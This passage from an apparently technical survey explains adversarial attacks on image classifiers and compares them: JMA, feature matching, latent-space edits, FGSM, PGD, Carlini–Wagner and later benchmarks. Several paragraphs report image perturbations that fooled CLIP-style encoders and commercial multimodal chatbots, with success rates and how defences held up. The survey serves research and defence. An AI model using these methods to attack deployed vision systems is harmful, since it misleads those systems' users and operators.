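$$d = \frac{m_t}{v^\top J J^\top v}\, J J^\top v ,$$

and the pixel change that produces it is $m_t\, J^\top v / \|J^\top v\|_2^2$. Since $J^\top v$ is the gradient difference $g_t$ from the previous section, this is the ordinary boundary step. With a single boundary to cross, going by way of the features gains nothing if the attacker prices the move correctly, and loses something otherwise. It becomes useful when the move has to satisfy several conditions at once.

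### Choosing the cheapest point in the target region

A targeted attack has one condition for each class that the target must beat. *JMA* (Tondi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) takes all of these conditions into account with a "Jacobian-induced Mahalanobis distance attack". A Mahalanobis distance counts a unit of movement as shorter in directions with more variation. Here $JJ^\top$ gives the variation by describing how equally strong random noise on every pixel value would spread through the features. A move in feature space therefore counts as shorter in directions where pixel changes shift the features easily.

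Tondi and colleagues work on the logits, one layer after the features, so their $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits. This changes little, because the last layer is linear. The attack has two stages:

1. For any displacement $d$ of the logits, find the smallest perturbation that produces it. The formula is the one above, and the squared cost is $d^\top (JJ^\top)^{-1} d$.
2. Among all displacements that make $t$ the highest-scoring class, find the one with the lowest cost:

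$$\min_d\ d^\top (JJ^\top)^{-1} d \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_t + d_t \ge z_k + d_k \ \text{ for every } k \neq t .$$

Solving the second stage directly would mean inverting a large matrix. Tondi and colleagues use a theorem of Wolfe's to replace the problem with an equivalent one, its dual, that has a single unknown $\lambda_k$ for each rival class. The perturbation turns out to be a mixture of the directions in which the target gains on its rivals,

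$$r = \sum_{k \neq t} \lambda_k \,(\nabla z_t - \nabla z_k) ,$$

and the attacker finds the weights by solving

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \tfrac12 \Bigl\| \sum_{k \neq t} \lambda_k (\nabla z_t - \nabla z_k) \Bigr\|_2^2 - \sum_{k \neq t} \lambda_k (z_k - z_t) .$$

This is a non-negative least squares problem, a quadratic fit whose unknowns can't be negative, and fast standard methods exist for solving it. A rival class that wouldn't prevent the move from reaching the target class gets a weight of zero. If only the current class has a positive weight, the formula reduces to the boundary step.

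The two-pixel example from the previous section shows the difference. There, a boundary step from $(0.4, 0.4)$ towards $t$ ended in the territory of a third class, $s$. The least squares problem gives a weight of 0.04 to the current class, 0.10 to $s$ and zero to $n$, so the perturbation is

$$r = 0.04\,(4, -3) + 0.10\,(1, -2) = (0.26, -0.32) .$$

It takes the image straight to $(0.66, 0.08)$, the nearest point at which $t$ ties for first place.

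On a real network, the accuracy of the computed perturbation depends on the accuracy of the linear approximation. If the full perturbation produces the target label, JMA searches back towards the original image for a shorter version that still works. If not, it takes a small step in the same direction, computes a new Jacobian and solves again. JMA computes the perturbation without restricting pixels to their legal range and clips the image afterwards.

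Tondi and colleagues tested the attack on three kinds of classifier, usually with 200 correctly classified images and random targets. An ordinary classifier has one output per class. A codeword classifier gives each class a string of plus and minus ones and chooses the class whose string best matches the outputs, so an attacker has to change many outputs together. A multi-label classifier has a separate yes-or-no output for each kind of object that might be in the picture. The table compares JMA with some other attacks. The first two tasks use German traffic signs, and the third uses the VOC2012 photographs, where the attacker had to reverse 10 of the 20 outputs.

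| Task | Attack | Success | Mean squared error (× 10⁻⁴) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classes | JMA | 81% | 1.6 | 7 |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 82% | 0.8 | 1,885 |
| Codewords | JMA | 98% | 1.5 | 9 |
| | Attack designed for codewords | 93% | 1.9 | 2,313 |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 31% | 1.1 | 1,454 |
| 10 of 20 labels | JMA | 88% | 2.7 | 278 |
| | Multi-label Carlini–Wagner | 72% | 0.3 | 2,184 |

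(The paper calls its measure of distortion mean squared error but gives the formula for the square root. The name fits the numbers better. As a root-mean-square change, 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ would be a twenty-fifth of one 8-bit step, and saving the image would erase it.)

JMA's clearest advantage is speed. On ordinary classes it was about 250 times as fast as Carlini and Wagner's attack at the same success rate, but its perturbations were about 1.4 times as long. Larger steps raised its success rate to 98% and its error to 4.3. Tondi and colleagues attribute the extra distortion to JMA's tendency to change all the scores, while the older attack mainly changes the target's. In a linear network, though, JMA's perturbations could not be longer than the older attack's, because JMA solves the linear problem exactly. At least part of the difference must therefore come from the network's curvature, which JMA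 cannot follow in a few large steps as the slower attack does with thousands of small corrections.

The codeword results are better evidence for the method itself, because JMA had a higher success rate and a smaller error than the attack designed for that task. The multi-label results depend on the network. On the network in the table, a smaller step size reduced JMA's error to 0.4 but also reduced its success rate to 56%, so the slower rival succeeded more often with a similar amount of distortion. On a 50-layer ResNet given the same task, JMA succeeded on 94% of images with an error of 0.5, while the rival never exceeded 59%. On MS-COCO, a harder set of photographs with 80 possible labels, JMA reversed 10 labels on every image when it attacked a transformer, while none of its three rivals succeeded on any image.

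The method also works with many classes. Against a vision transformer with 2,000 ImageNet classes, JMA reached 99% success with a typical change of about half an 8-bit step. The attack took more than seven minutes per image, mostly because the least squares problem had 1,999 unknowns. Tondi and colleagues ran no other attack on this network, so it isn't clear whether another could have done better.

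LOTS, one of the rivals, chooses its target point in advance. In these tests it averaged the logits of up to 20 images that had the target labels, then reduced the Euclidean distance between the attacked image's logits and that average. When Tondi and colleagues took target labels from the VOC2012 training set and attacked the 50-layer ResNet, LOTS succeeded on 83% of images with a mean squared error of 0.02, or a typical pixel change of 36 steps out of 255. JMA succeeded on all of them with a typical change of about half a step. LOTS doesn't limit the pixel change, so some of this distortion was avoidable, but much of it comes from aiming for one particular point when any point in the target's region would do.

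### Copying another image's features

An attacker may still have a reason to aim for a particular point. An image that has only just crossed a boundary has an unusual set of features, and one whose features match those of a real photograph may not. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, looked for the image closest in feature space to a chosen "guide" photograph $x_g$, while keeping it close in pixels to the source photograph $x$:

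$$\min_{r}\ \|\phi_k(x + r) - \phi_k(x_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|r\|_\infty < \delta .$$

Here $\phi_k$ stands for the activations of any chosen layer $k$. In the experiments, $\delta$ was usually 10 on the 255-step pixel scale, and most tests used CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet.

Although the formula doesn't include labels, matching the guide's features usually gave the altered image the guide's label. For 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, with features matched at the layer just before the class scores, CaffeNet gave the altered image the guide's label in 95 cases and never gave it the source's label. Other networks gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases. This is expected because the last layer maps nearly equal features to nearly equal logits.

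With $\delta = 10$, the remaining distance between the altered image and the guide averaged 12% of the original distance. For 71 of 100 pairs, the two images also had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images of the guide's class. Sabour and colleagues found that the altered image's features fitted into that neighbourhood about as well as those of real photographs. Images made with Szegedy and colleagues' method, which aims only for a label, did not fit in nearly as well.

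Matching the guide's features did not make the source look like the guide. A picture of a car could have almost the same activations as a picture of a dog, with no visible trace of the dog. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* connects this to how networks are trained. In an ordinary network, pictures that look very different can share the same features. In networks trained to resist attacks, images with similar features also tend to look similar to people, and a recognisable picture can be recovered from the features alone. Copying a guide's features in such a network should therefore require a visible change.

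Feature matching moves an image well beyond the range where the Jacobian formula is accurate. Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source image and solved the same problem. The resulting images stayed at least 80% of the original distance from the guide, whereas optimising through the real network reduced that distance to 50% or less for all but the earliest layers. Sabour and colleagues took this as evidence against applying Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation to images of this kind. A linear approximation may be accurate enough for the short move to the nearest boundary, but not for the move to another photograph.

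The match may not depend on training either. In an untrained CaffeNet with random weights, the remaining distance at $\delta = 10$ averaged 26%. With more carefully chosen random weights, it averaged 12%, the same as for the trained network. This fits better with the idea that a network's extreme sensitivity exists before training than with the idea that training creates it. However, an untrained network has no meaningful classes, so the result concerns only how freely the features move.

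With low-resolution pictures and handwritten digits, Sabour and colleagues sometimes had to allow such a large change that traces of the guide became visible. In a version of CaffeNet trained further to recognise photographic styles, the method often failed at the layer before the class scores, although matching the class scores themselves still worked.

### Which layer to copy

On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the images that Sabour and colleagues made with one network, though usually without assigning the guide's label. In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019), Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues tried to make images that other networks would also give the target label. They reasoned that networks trained on similar data learn similar features, so a change to one network's features should also change those of another.

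They altered each source image to match a target image's activations at one layer of a network they had full access to, then tested the result on a different network. For each source image, they picked a target class at random and, from a small library of images in that class, chose the one whose activations were furthest from the source's. No pixel value could change by more than 0.07 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 18 on a scale of 0 to 255. They compared this method with three attacks that optimise the class scores directly. The table shows the share of images to which a 50-layer ResNet assigned the target label.

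| Images | Network used to make them | Feature matching | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 75.1% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 55.6% | 37.7% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-121 | 2.6% | 2.3% |

With ten classes, feature matching is much better at producing the target label, but on ImageNet this advantage almost disappears. An attacker who wanted a particular label from an unfamiliar ImageNet network would have failed almost every time, even though feature matching caused many more errors of any kind (81% against 48%). Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that roughly the same directions lead out of a class in both ImageNet networks, but that the other classes are arranged differently.

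The choice of layer mattered a great deal. The best layer was deep in DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, near the middle of VGG-19, and fairly early in DenseNet-121 on ImageNet. The final layer of class scores was not the best in any of these cases. For a given source network, the pattern across layers was much the same whichever network was attacked, so an attacker could find a good layer using their own substitute network.

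Inkawhich and colleagues looked for a property that would identify the good layers in advance. On CIFAR-10, the angle between two images' activations in the good layers was much larger when the images came from different classes. But the layer that separated the classes most was not always the best, and none of the layers they measured in the ImageNet network separated the classes well. Matching a single photograph's activations in such a layer may not move an image into a large region of the target class. They suggest aiming for the average of many target images instead, but LOTS did poorly on multi-label pictures, which suggests that an average may not correspond to any plausible image.

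### Editing styles and latent codes

Attacks on style or latent codes drop the usual limit on pixel changes and depend on a decoder to keep the picture natural. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, changed only the mean and spread of each channel's activations, which affect things like colour and sharpness, and had a decoder redraw the photograph. The pixel changes were much larger than those of a standard pixel attack. Even so, when people had three seconds to choose the more realistic of the original and altered pictures, they chose the altered one 41.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they could not tell the two apart. Xu, Tao and Zhang, in *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features*, give an example in which the style attack changed some pixel value by all 255 steps, while a pixel attack succeeded with changes of at most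 16. They also warn that the visible effect of a fixed change in a feature's value can vary greatly with the feature and its starting value. Shukla and Banerjee (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space*, trained a generator with no fixed pixel limit and report targeted success rates of 92.86% on handwritten digits and 85.74% on CIFAR-10. But they trained the classifier together with the generator and rewarded the classifier for giving the generated pictures the target label, so these rates are weak evidence that the method would fool a classifier someone else had trained.

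### Embeddings shared by images and text

All the classifiers so far have a fixed list of classes, but a vision-language model such as CLIP uses text instead. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together to place a photograph and its caption close to each other in a single feature space, called an embedding space. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) explains that CLIP classifies a picture by comparing the picture's embedding with those of several text prompts, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the best match.

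The geometry is the same as in the last layer, with each prompt's embedding in place of a class's weights $w_k$. The boundary between two prompts is flat and perpendicular to the difference between their embeddings. But the attacker has a wider choice of targets, because anyone can add a class by writing a sentence. The target can be anything that a sentence or another picture can describe.

*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) showed that an attacker could alter an image or a sound so that its embedding landed close to that of an arbitrary target in another modality, such as an unrelated text. The altered inputs misled image generation, text generation, classification and audio retrieval, even though the attacker did not know which task they would be used for. The attack also transferred to Amazon's proprietary Titan embedding. *Breaking the Illusion* (2025), which proposes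 a defence, explains that the attack works across tasks because it corrupts the embedding itself, and every system that relies on the embedding inherits the error.

Many chatbots that accept pictures first process them with an image encoder of this kind. In *SGHA-Attack* (2026), altered pictures led GPT-4o to describe a monkey as a baseball player and Gemini 2.0 to describe a box as a person launching a kite. The attack matched features at several layers instead of only the final embedding, and its effects survived image compression better than those of two other attacks. That fits Inkawhich and colleagues' finding that the last layer is seldom the best one to match.

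In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), Jia, Qin and colleagues measured how often this works on commercial models whose weights are secret. They altered 1,000 photographs to match the features of unrelated target pictures in openly available encoders, changing each pixel value by at most 16 steps. Six commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then described the target's subject in 75.0% of cases on average, compared with 58.9% for the best earlier attack. In August 2026 they repeated the test on five newer models. The average was 66.7%, ranging from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

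These rates are far above the 2.6% that Inkawhich and colleagues reached on ImageNet, but they measure different things. Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the model's description of the altered picture with its description of the target, and counted a similarity score of 0.5 or more as a success. A loosely related description can meet that threshold, whereas success on ImageNet requires the classifier to give one exact label out of 1,000.

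Standard defences that first clean up the picture lowered the attack's success rate but didn't stop it. On a smaller set of 100 pairs, the average success rate over the six models fell from 85.5% with no defence to 80.3% with JPEG compression and 58.7% with the most effective of the six defences tested. The undefended rate was about ten points higher on this set than on the full 1,000 pairs, so the rates with defences may also be somewhat higher than they would be on the full set. The test-time counterattack, which *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* builds on, works in the embedding space instead. It adds a second small perturbation to each incoming picture to push the picture's embedding away from where it started, in case an attacker had moved it there.

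The shape of the embedding space may matter too. Nearly all models trained to bring pictures and captions together still keep them in two separate regions, with a "modality gap" between them. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, prove that, under certain conditions, training leaves a gap perpendicular to the directions in which pictures differ from each other and to those in which captions differ from each other. They also found that shifting one group towards the other made many models' answers more stable when the embeddings changed slightly, without reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs.

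Closing the gap does not necessarily protect against altered pictures. Their tests used random noise, rounding and rephrased captions, not deliberate attacks. If the gap is at right angles to the differences between captions, shifting all the captions along it by the same amount does not move the boundary between any two of them, so an attacker who moves only the picture has just as far to go. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) likewise concludes that the gap has no single consequence or remedy that holds for every task.

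## How boundary steps compare with gradient-based additive perturbations

A boundary step is itself a gradient-based additive perturbation. Its direction is the difference between two gradients, and the attacker adds the resulting perturbation to the image. DeepFool, which takes boundary steps, differs from attacks such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in the function the attacker differentiates, the length of each step and when the attack stops.

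### A logit difference or a loss

The boundary step follows $g_t = \nabla z_t - \nabla z_c$, the direction in which the target class gains on the current one. FGSM and most of its successors follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which people also minimise when they train a classifier. For a target class the loss is $L_t = -\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the softmax probability of $t$, and its gradient satisfies

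$$-\nabla L_t = \sum_{k \neq t} p_k\,(\nabla z_t - \nabla z_k) .$$

Each term in brackets is the direction that raises $t$'s score relative to one rival class. A gradient step that lowers the loss therefore follows a weighted sum of these boundary directions, where each weight is the rival's current probability. With only two classes, the sum has one term, so the loss gradient lies exactly along $g_t$ and differs from it only in length.

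An untargeted attack instead raises the loss of the current class by following $\nabla L_c = \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\, g_k$, which may not lead to the nearest boundary. If there are no other classes, the mixing bowl's invented logits of 14, 11 and 2 give probabilities of about 95% for "mixing bowl", 5% for "eggnog" and 0.0006% for "viaduct". An attack on the loss would move almost straight toward "eggnog", while DeepFool would move toward "viaduct", whose boundary was closer with the gradient norms used earlier.

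The choice of function can also decide whether an attack works. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that distillation made the logits about 80 times larger. This made the softmax probabilities so extreme that their gradients rounded to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic, so attacks that relied on those gradients, including DeepFool, failed. Carlini and Wagner's own attack uses logits, and it succeeded on every image. Distillation should not affect a boundary step computed from logits, because multiplying every logit by the same number leaves the step unchanged.

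### The update rules

The rules below are for targeted attacks. For an untargeted attack, replace $-\nabla L_t$ with $\nabla L_c$.

FGSM takes one step, in which every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount $\epsilon$:

$$r = -\epsilon\, \operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla L_t(x)\bigr) .$$

Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM by applying their argument about linear scores to a linear approximation of the loss. The result is exact for logistic regression, a linear model with two classes. On a logistic regression model that classified handwritten 3s and 7s, FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$ raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. FGSM needs only one gradient, but it doesn't check whether the label has changed.

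Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the step with a smaller size $\alpha$:

$$x_{i+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\bigl( x_i - \alpha\, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla L_t(x_i)) \bigr) .$$

The clip keeps every pixel value within $\epsilon$ of its original value and inside the valid range. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was one 8-bit intensity level, and attacks with an $\epsilon$ of 16 levels, for example, ran for 20 iterations.

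On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, untargeted FGSM halved the accuracy of the Inception v3 classifier even when each pixel value could change by at most two steps on the 8-bit scale. Accuracy then stayed at about the same level until the limit reached 32 steps, and fell to almost zero only at 128, where people could no longer recognise the pictures either. The iterated attack made finer changes and fooled the network more often at limits below 48. For the targeted version, Kurakin and colleagues chose the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Untargeted attacks often produced what they called uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog, though these are ideal for an attacker who wants a plausible wrong label.

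Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x_{i+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\bigl( x_i - \alpha\, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla L_t(x_i)) \bigr) ,$$

where $\Pi_{x,\epsilon}$ moves the image to the nearest point within the budget. For the L-infinity norm this is the same operation as the clip. What they added was to start from random points inside the budget and run the attack many times. For an L2 budget, the usual version replaces the sign with the gradient scaled to a fixed length. With two classes, each of its steps then points the same way as a boundary step from the same image.

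Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The endpoints were far apart but had almost equal losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a much higher loss within the perturbation budget. Even if so, PGD may not find the smallest perturbation, because an image with a very high loss usually lies well beyond the boundary.

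Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for a small perturbation directly:

$$\min_r\ \|r\|_2^2 + \mu \max\Bigl( \max_{k \neq t} z_k(x+r) - z_t(x+r),\ -\kappa \Bigr) .$$

The first term is the size of the perturbation. The second is the lead of the highest other logit over $t$'s logit, so it accounts for third classes, which the boundary step ignores. This term keeps pushing until $t$'s logit exceeds every other by the confidence parameter $\kappa$, so a tie is enough when $\kappa = 0$. The Adam optimiser chooses the steps, and an outer search looks for the smallest weight $\mu$ that works. In the published tests, the search tried 20 values of $\mu$ with 10,000 steps for each.

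| Attack | Function differentiated | Length of a step | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary step | Logit of $t$ minus logit of $c$ | Margin divided by the gradient's norm | When the label changes |
| FGSM | Loss | $\epsilon$ for every pixel value | After one step |
| Iterated FGSM | Loss | $\alpha$ for every pixel value, with the total limited to $\epsilon$ | After a fixed number of steps |
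| PGD | Loss | As for iterated FGSM, from a random start | After a fixed number of steps |
| Carlini–Wagner | Squared size plus a weighted logit difference | Chosen by the optimiser | After a fixed number of steps for each $\mu$ |

Carlini and Wagner tried seven functions in place of the second term. On handwritten digits with random target classes, cross-entropy gave perturbations about 25% longer than the logit difference did. Functions that used the probability itself succeeded on only about half the images. They explain that the target's probability barely changes near the original image and then rises steeply, so no single $\mu$ works along the whole path.

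This explanation works for the functions built on the probability but less well for cross-entropy. The weights in the cross-entropy gradient add up to $1 - p_t$, which is close to 1 at the original image, so the gradient is not small there. A likelier reason is that cross-entropy keeps falling as the logit of $t$ rises further above the others, even after $t$ is the top class, whereas the logit-difference loss stops falling once the gap reaches $\kappa$.

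They also found that the target's logit changes almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. This agrees with Melamed and colleagues' finding that a linear approximation works well over such distances.

### Each step is shortest in its own norm

In the two-pixel example, the margin against $t$ is 2.0 and $g_t = (4, -3)$. A targeted sign step changes the pixels by $(\epsilon, -\epsilon)$, which lowers the margin by $4\epsilon + 3\epsilon = 7\epsilon$, so the step reaches the boundary at $\epsilon = 2/7$.

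| Step | Change in pixels | Largest change | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary step | (0.32, −0.24) | 0.32 | 0.400 |
| Sign step | (0.286, −0.286) | 0.286 | 0.404 |

The L2 norm adds up the squares of the changes, so the shortest step changes a pixel more if the margin is more sensitive to it. In the L-infinity norm, once one pixel has moved by 0.286, moving the other by the same amount does not increase the norm, and any movement in the right direction helps.

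With $n$ pixel values, the sign step's L2 length divided by the boundary step's is

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\|g_t\|_2}{\|g_t\|_1} ,$$

which is about 1.01 here. It equals 1 when all the entries of $g_t$ have the same absolute size, and it can never exceed $\sqrt{n}$, or about 388 for a photograph of 150,528 values. More pixels do not widen the gap by themselves, but they leave room for the gradient to be more unequal.

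If the gradient's entries followed a bell curve, the sign step would be about 1.25 times as long as the boundary step for any large image. If 1% of the pixel values accounted for nearly all of the gradient, in equal shares, the sign step would be ten times as long, because it would change the other 99% just as much with almost no effect on the margin. The boundary step is larger in the L-infinity norm. For a photograph with bell-curve gradients, its largest change to any pixel value would be about 3.6 times the sign step's.

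The comparison so far assumes a single boundary. With the third class $s$ from the earlier example, the sign step reaches $t$'s region after a change of 0.30 per pixel, which is an L2 length of 0.42. Continuing in the boundary step's direction takes a length of 0.45, so here the sign step is shorter in both norms.

### DeepFool's comparison in 2015

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared untargeted DeepFool with FGSM by dividing the L2 norm of each perturbation by the L2 norm of the image. The table gives the average of this ratio and the time per image.

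| Network | Images | DeepFool | FGSM | DeepFool time | FGSM time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | 0.80 s | 0.08 s |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | 0.51 s | 0.05 s |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 1.10 s | 0.18 s |
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.11 s | 0.02 s |

FGSM's average perturbation was 25 times as large as DeepFool's on GoogLeNet and five times as large on the CIFAR-10 network. On the digit images, it was as large as the image itself. Szegedy and colleagues' older method almost matched DeepFool on the CIFAR-10 network, with an average perturbation of 0.024, but took more than 50 seconds per image.

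These figures exaggerate FGSM's disadvantage. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave FGSM a single $\epsilon$ for each network, the smallest that fooled 90% of the images. Easily fooled images therefore received as much noise as resistant ones, whereas DeepFool fitted its perturbation to each image. Measuring perturbations in the L2 norm also favours DeepFool. When the L-infinity version of DeepFool was compared with FGSM in the L-infinity norm, its advantage on the CIFAR-10 network shrank from about five times to three (0.008 against 0.024). The single $\epsilon$ probably explains some of the remaining gap.

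Carlini and Wagner later searched for the smallest $\epsilon$ that worked on each image. On Inception v3, when any wrong class counted as success, FGSM, iterated FGSM and their own L-infinity attack all succeeded on every image with an average change of 0.004. That is one 8-bit step, so this test could not distinguish the attacks. On CIFAR-10, iterated FGSM needed 0.0078, slightly less than the 0.0092 their attack needed, and FGSM needed 0.015.

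A single sign step is much less useful when the attacker wants a particular label. With a random target class on ImageNet, FGSM succeeded on 2% of images and the iterated version on 99%. One step in a fixed direction can easily end up in another class's region, and a larger $\epsilon$ doesn't correct the direction.

In the same tests, DeepFool's untargeted perturbations were much larger in the L2 norm than those from Carlini and Wagner's attack. They averaged 0.91 on ImageNet and 0.85 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.32 and 0.17. Carlini and Wagner's attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L-infinity attacks.

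Perturbation size also mattered when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks further on adversarial examples. Training on DeepFool's images increased the CIFAR-10 network's average distance to the boundary, measured with DeepFool, by about 40%. Training on FGSM's images could reduce this distance, and it raised the error rate on ordinary pictures from 11.5% to 21.2%. The researchers suspected that FGSM's perturbations were too large, and found that making DeepFool's perturbations two or three times larger also made the trained network less robust.

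Fixed budgets can still be useful for training. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on PGD examples with a fixed budget, and the networks correctly classified 89% of digits and 46% of CIFAR-10 images under the strongest attacks the researchers tried.

### Stopping PGD early

PGD normally uses most of its budget even when a much smaller change would be enough. *PGD-Imp* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides the budget into many small steps that start near zero and gradually grow, and stops as soon as the image, rounded to 8 bits, has the wrong label. The stopping rule is DeepFool's, applied to PGD.

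Each change was measured separately on a 50-layer ResNet with a budget of two 8-bit steps. Every version succeeded on at least 99.9% of images.

| Version | L2 length |
|---|---|
| PGD, 100 iterations | 2.44 |
| With growing steps | 1.75 |
| With early stopping | 1.60 |
| With both | 0.86 |

Using small steps seems to matter more than increasing the step size during the attack. With a budget of eight and early stopping, small steps of constant size gave an L2 length of 0.96, and growing steps gave 0.89. With growing steps, the attack took 34 iterations on average and changed no pixel value by more than one 8-bit level, so an L2 length of 0.89 means that about a third of the values changed.

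A targeted version, aimed at the least likely class, succeeded on every image with an average perturbation length of 1.42. Li and colleagues compared their attack only with attacks that limit changes in colour, frequency or other perceptual properties, not with DeepFool or the minimum-norm attacks below. SuperDeepFool's median perturbation length on an ordinary 50-layer ResNet was 0.09, but comparing the two lengths would be unfair because a perturbation of 0.09, spread evenly over the picture, is about a seventeenth of an 8-bit step, and rounding would erase it.

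### Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides gradient attacks into two families. Fixed-budget attacks, such as FGSM and PGD, look for the highest loss within a given $\epsilon$. Minimum-norm attacks, such as DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

An attack can also reach the boundary from the other side. Finlay, Pooladian and Oberman (2019), in *The LogBarrier Adversarial Attack*, add random noise until the network misclassifies the image, then move the image back towards the original while keeping it misclassified. At each stage they minimise

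$$\|r\|_2^2 - \lambda \log\Bigl( \max_{k \neq c} f_k(x+r) - f_c(x+r) \Bigr) ,$$

where $f_k$ is the network's output for class $k$. The logarithm acts as a wall, because the second term grows without limit as the image approaches the boundary. They then reduce $\lambda$ in stages, which lets the image settle closer to the boundary. If a step takes it across, they move it back along the same line until the network misclassifies it again. The attack doesn't use the training loss at all.

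LogBarrier's perturbations had an average L2 length of 0.38 on an ImageNet ResNet, compared with 0.42 for PGD and 0.89 for Carlini–Wagner. On handwritten digits, they were slightly longer than Carlini–Wagner's (1.29 against 1.27). In the L-infinity norm, they were smaller than iterated FGSM's on digits and on two CIFAR-10 networks, but over five times as large on ImageNet (0.0127 against 0.0024). In the ImageNet test, Finlay and colleagues required LogBarrier to push the correct class out of the network's top five, which is harder than just changing the label.

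Two later attacks, DDN (decoupled direction and norm) and FMN (fast minimum-norm), combine PGD's steps with a budget that changes during the run. DDN follows the normalised gradient and separately adjusts the perturbation's length, shortening it after a success and lengthening it after a failure. FMN uses the same idea in several norms. According to Scionis and colleagues, FMN keeps the best perturbation found so far, reduces the budget towards that perturbation's size after a success, and otherwise raises the budget.

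FAB (fast adaptive boundary) is more similar to DeepFool. Both step to a linear approximation of the boundary, but FAB includes the legal pixel range in the calculation and keeps pulling the image back towards the original.

### How the attacks rank

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and tested the better ones on four ImageNet networks. Each attack could use at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the outputs, and backward passes, which compute a gradient. For fixed-budget attacks, they searched for the smallest $\epsilon$ that worked on each image, which removes the problem with the 2015 comparison.

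They scored each attack against the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found for each image. If $D$ is an attack's average distance, $D^*$ is the average of the smallest distances, and $\epsilon_0$ is the largest of those smallest distances, the score amounts to

$$\frac{\epsilon_0 - D}{\epsilon_0 - D^*} ,$$

counting any distance above $\epsilon_0$ as $\epsilon_0$. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents this as a way to check whether robustness tests are themselves reliable. The scale is lenient. If the best attacks needed 0.2 on average and 1.0 for the hardest image, an attack that needed twice as much on average would still score 75%.

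The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results. "Success" means the attack changed the label with a perturbation of any size. The L2 version of FGSM steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign. Auto-PGD, which is part of AutoAttack, is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Norm | Attack | Success | Score | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | DDN | 100% | 92.9% | 998 | 998 |
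| L2 | Auto-PGD | 100% | 92.9% | 775 | 755 |
| L2 | FMN | 99.5% | 90.8% | 998 | 998 |
| L2 | DeepFool | 98.6% | 40.6% | 256 | 255 |
| L2 | FGSM, L2 version | 97.6% | 37.9% | 41 | 20 |
| L-infinity | Auto-PGD | 100% | 97.5% | 775 | 755 |
| L-infinity | Iterated FGSM | 99.9% | 94.6% | 999 | 989 |
| L-infinity | FGSM | 97.6% | 62.9% | 40 | 20 |
| L-infinity | Carlini–Wagner | 86.2% | 62.5% | 1,321 | 640 |
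| L-infinity | DeepFool | 98.3% | 46.8% | 129 | 128 |

DeepFool no longer has a large advantage over FGSM. The two are close in the L2 norm, and FGSM is ahead in the L-infinity norm, where DeepFool's perturbations were two to three times smaller than FGSM's in 2015. Adjusting FGSM's perturbation budget for each image probably explains part of this reversal. The networks are also different. Four of the five had some defence against attacks, and DeepFool's errors can be especially large on defended networks, so its low score is weaker evidence about undefended ones.

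DeepFool also stops at the first wrong label, after about a quarter of the permitted passes, while DDN and FMN use nearly all of theirs to shorten the perturbation. Almost all of the top attacks normalise the gradient or otherwise keep its size from determining the step length, and none of those ranked first uses a fixed step size. FAB is in neither the top five nor the bottom five in these two norms. One version of its code computes the difference between two logits' gradients with two backward passes when one would be enough, which puts it at a disadvantage when passes are limited.

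An attack's implementation can matter as much as the choice of attack. On ImageNet in the L2 norm, one version of Auto-PGD scored 95.9% and another 36.2%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the weaker version used cross-entropy loss, while the stronger one used a logit difference divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. They did not test the loss separately from the rest of the code, but the result agrees with Carlini and Wagner's finding that logit differences work better.

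### Measuring distance or testing a budget
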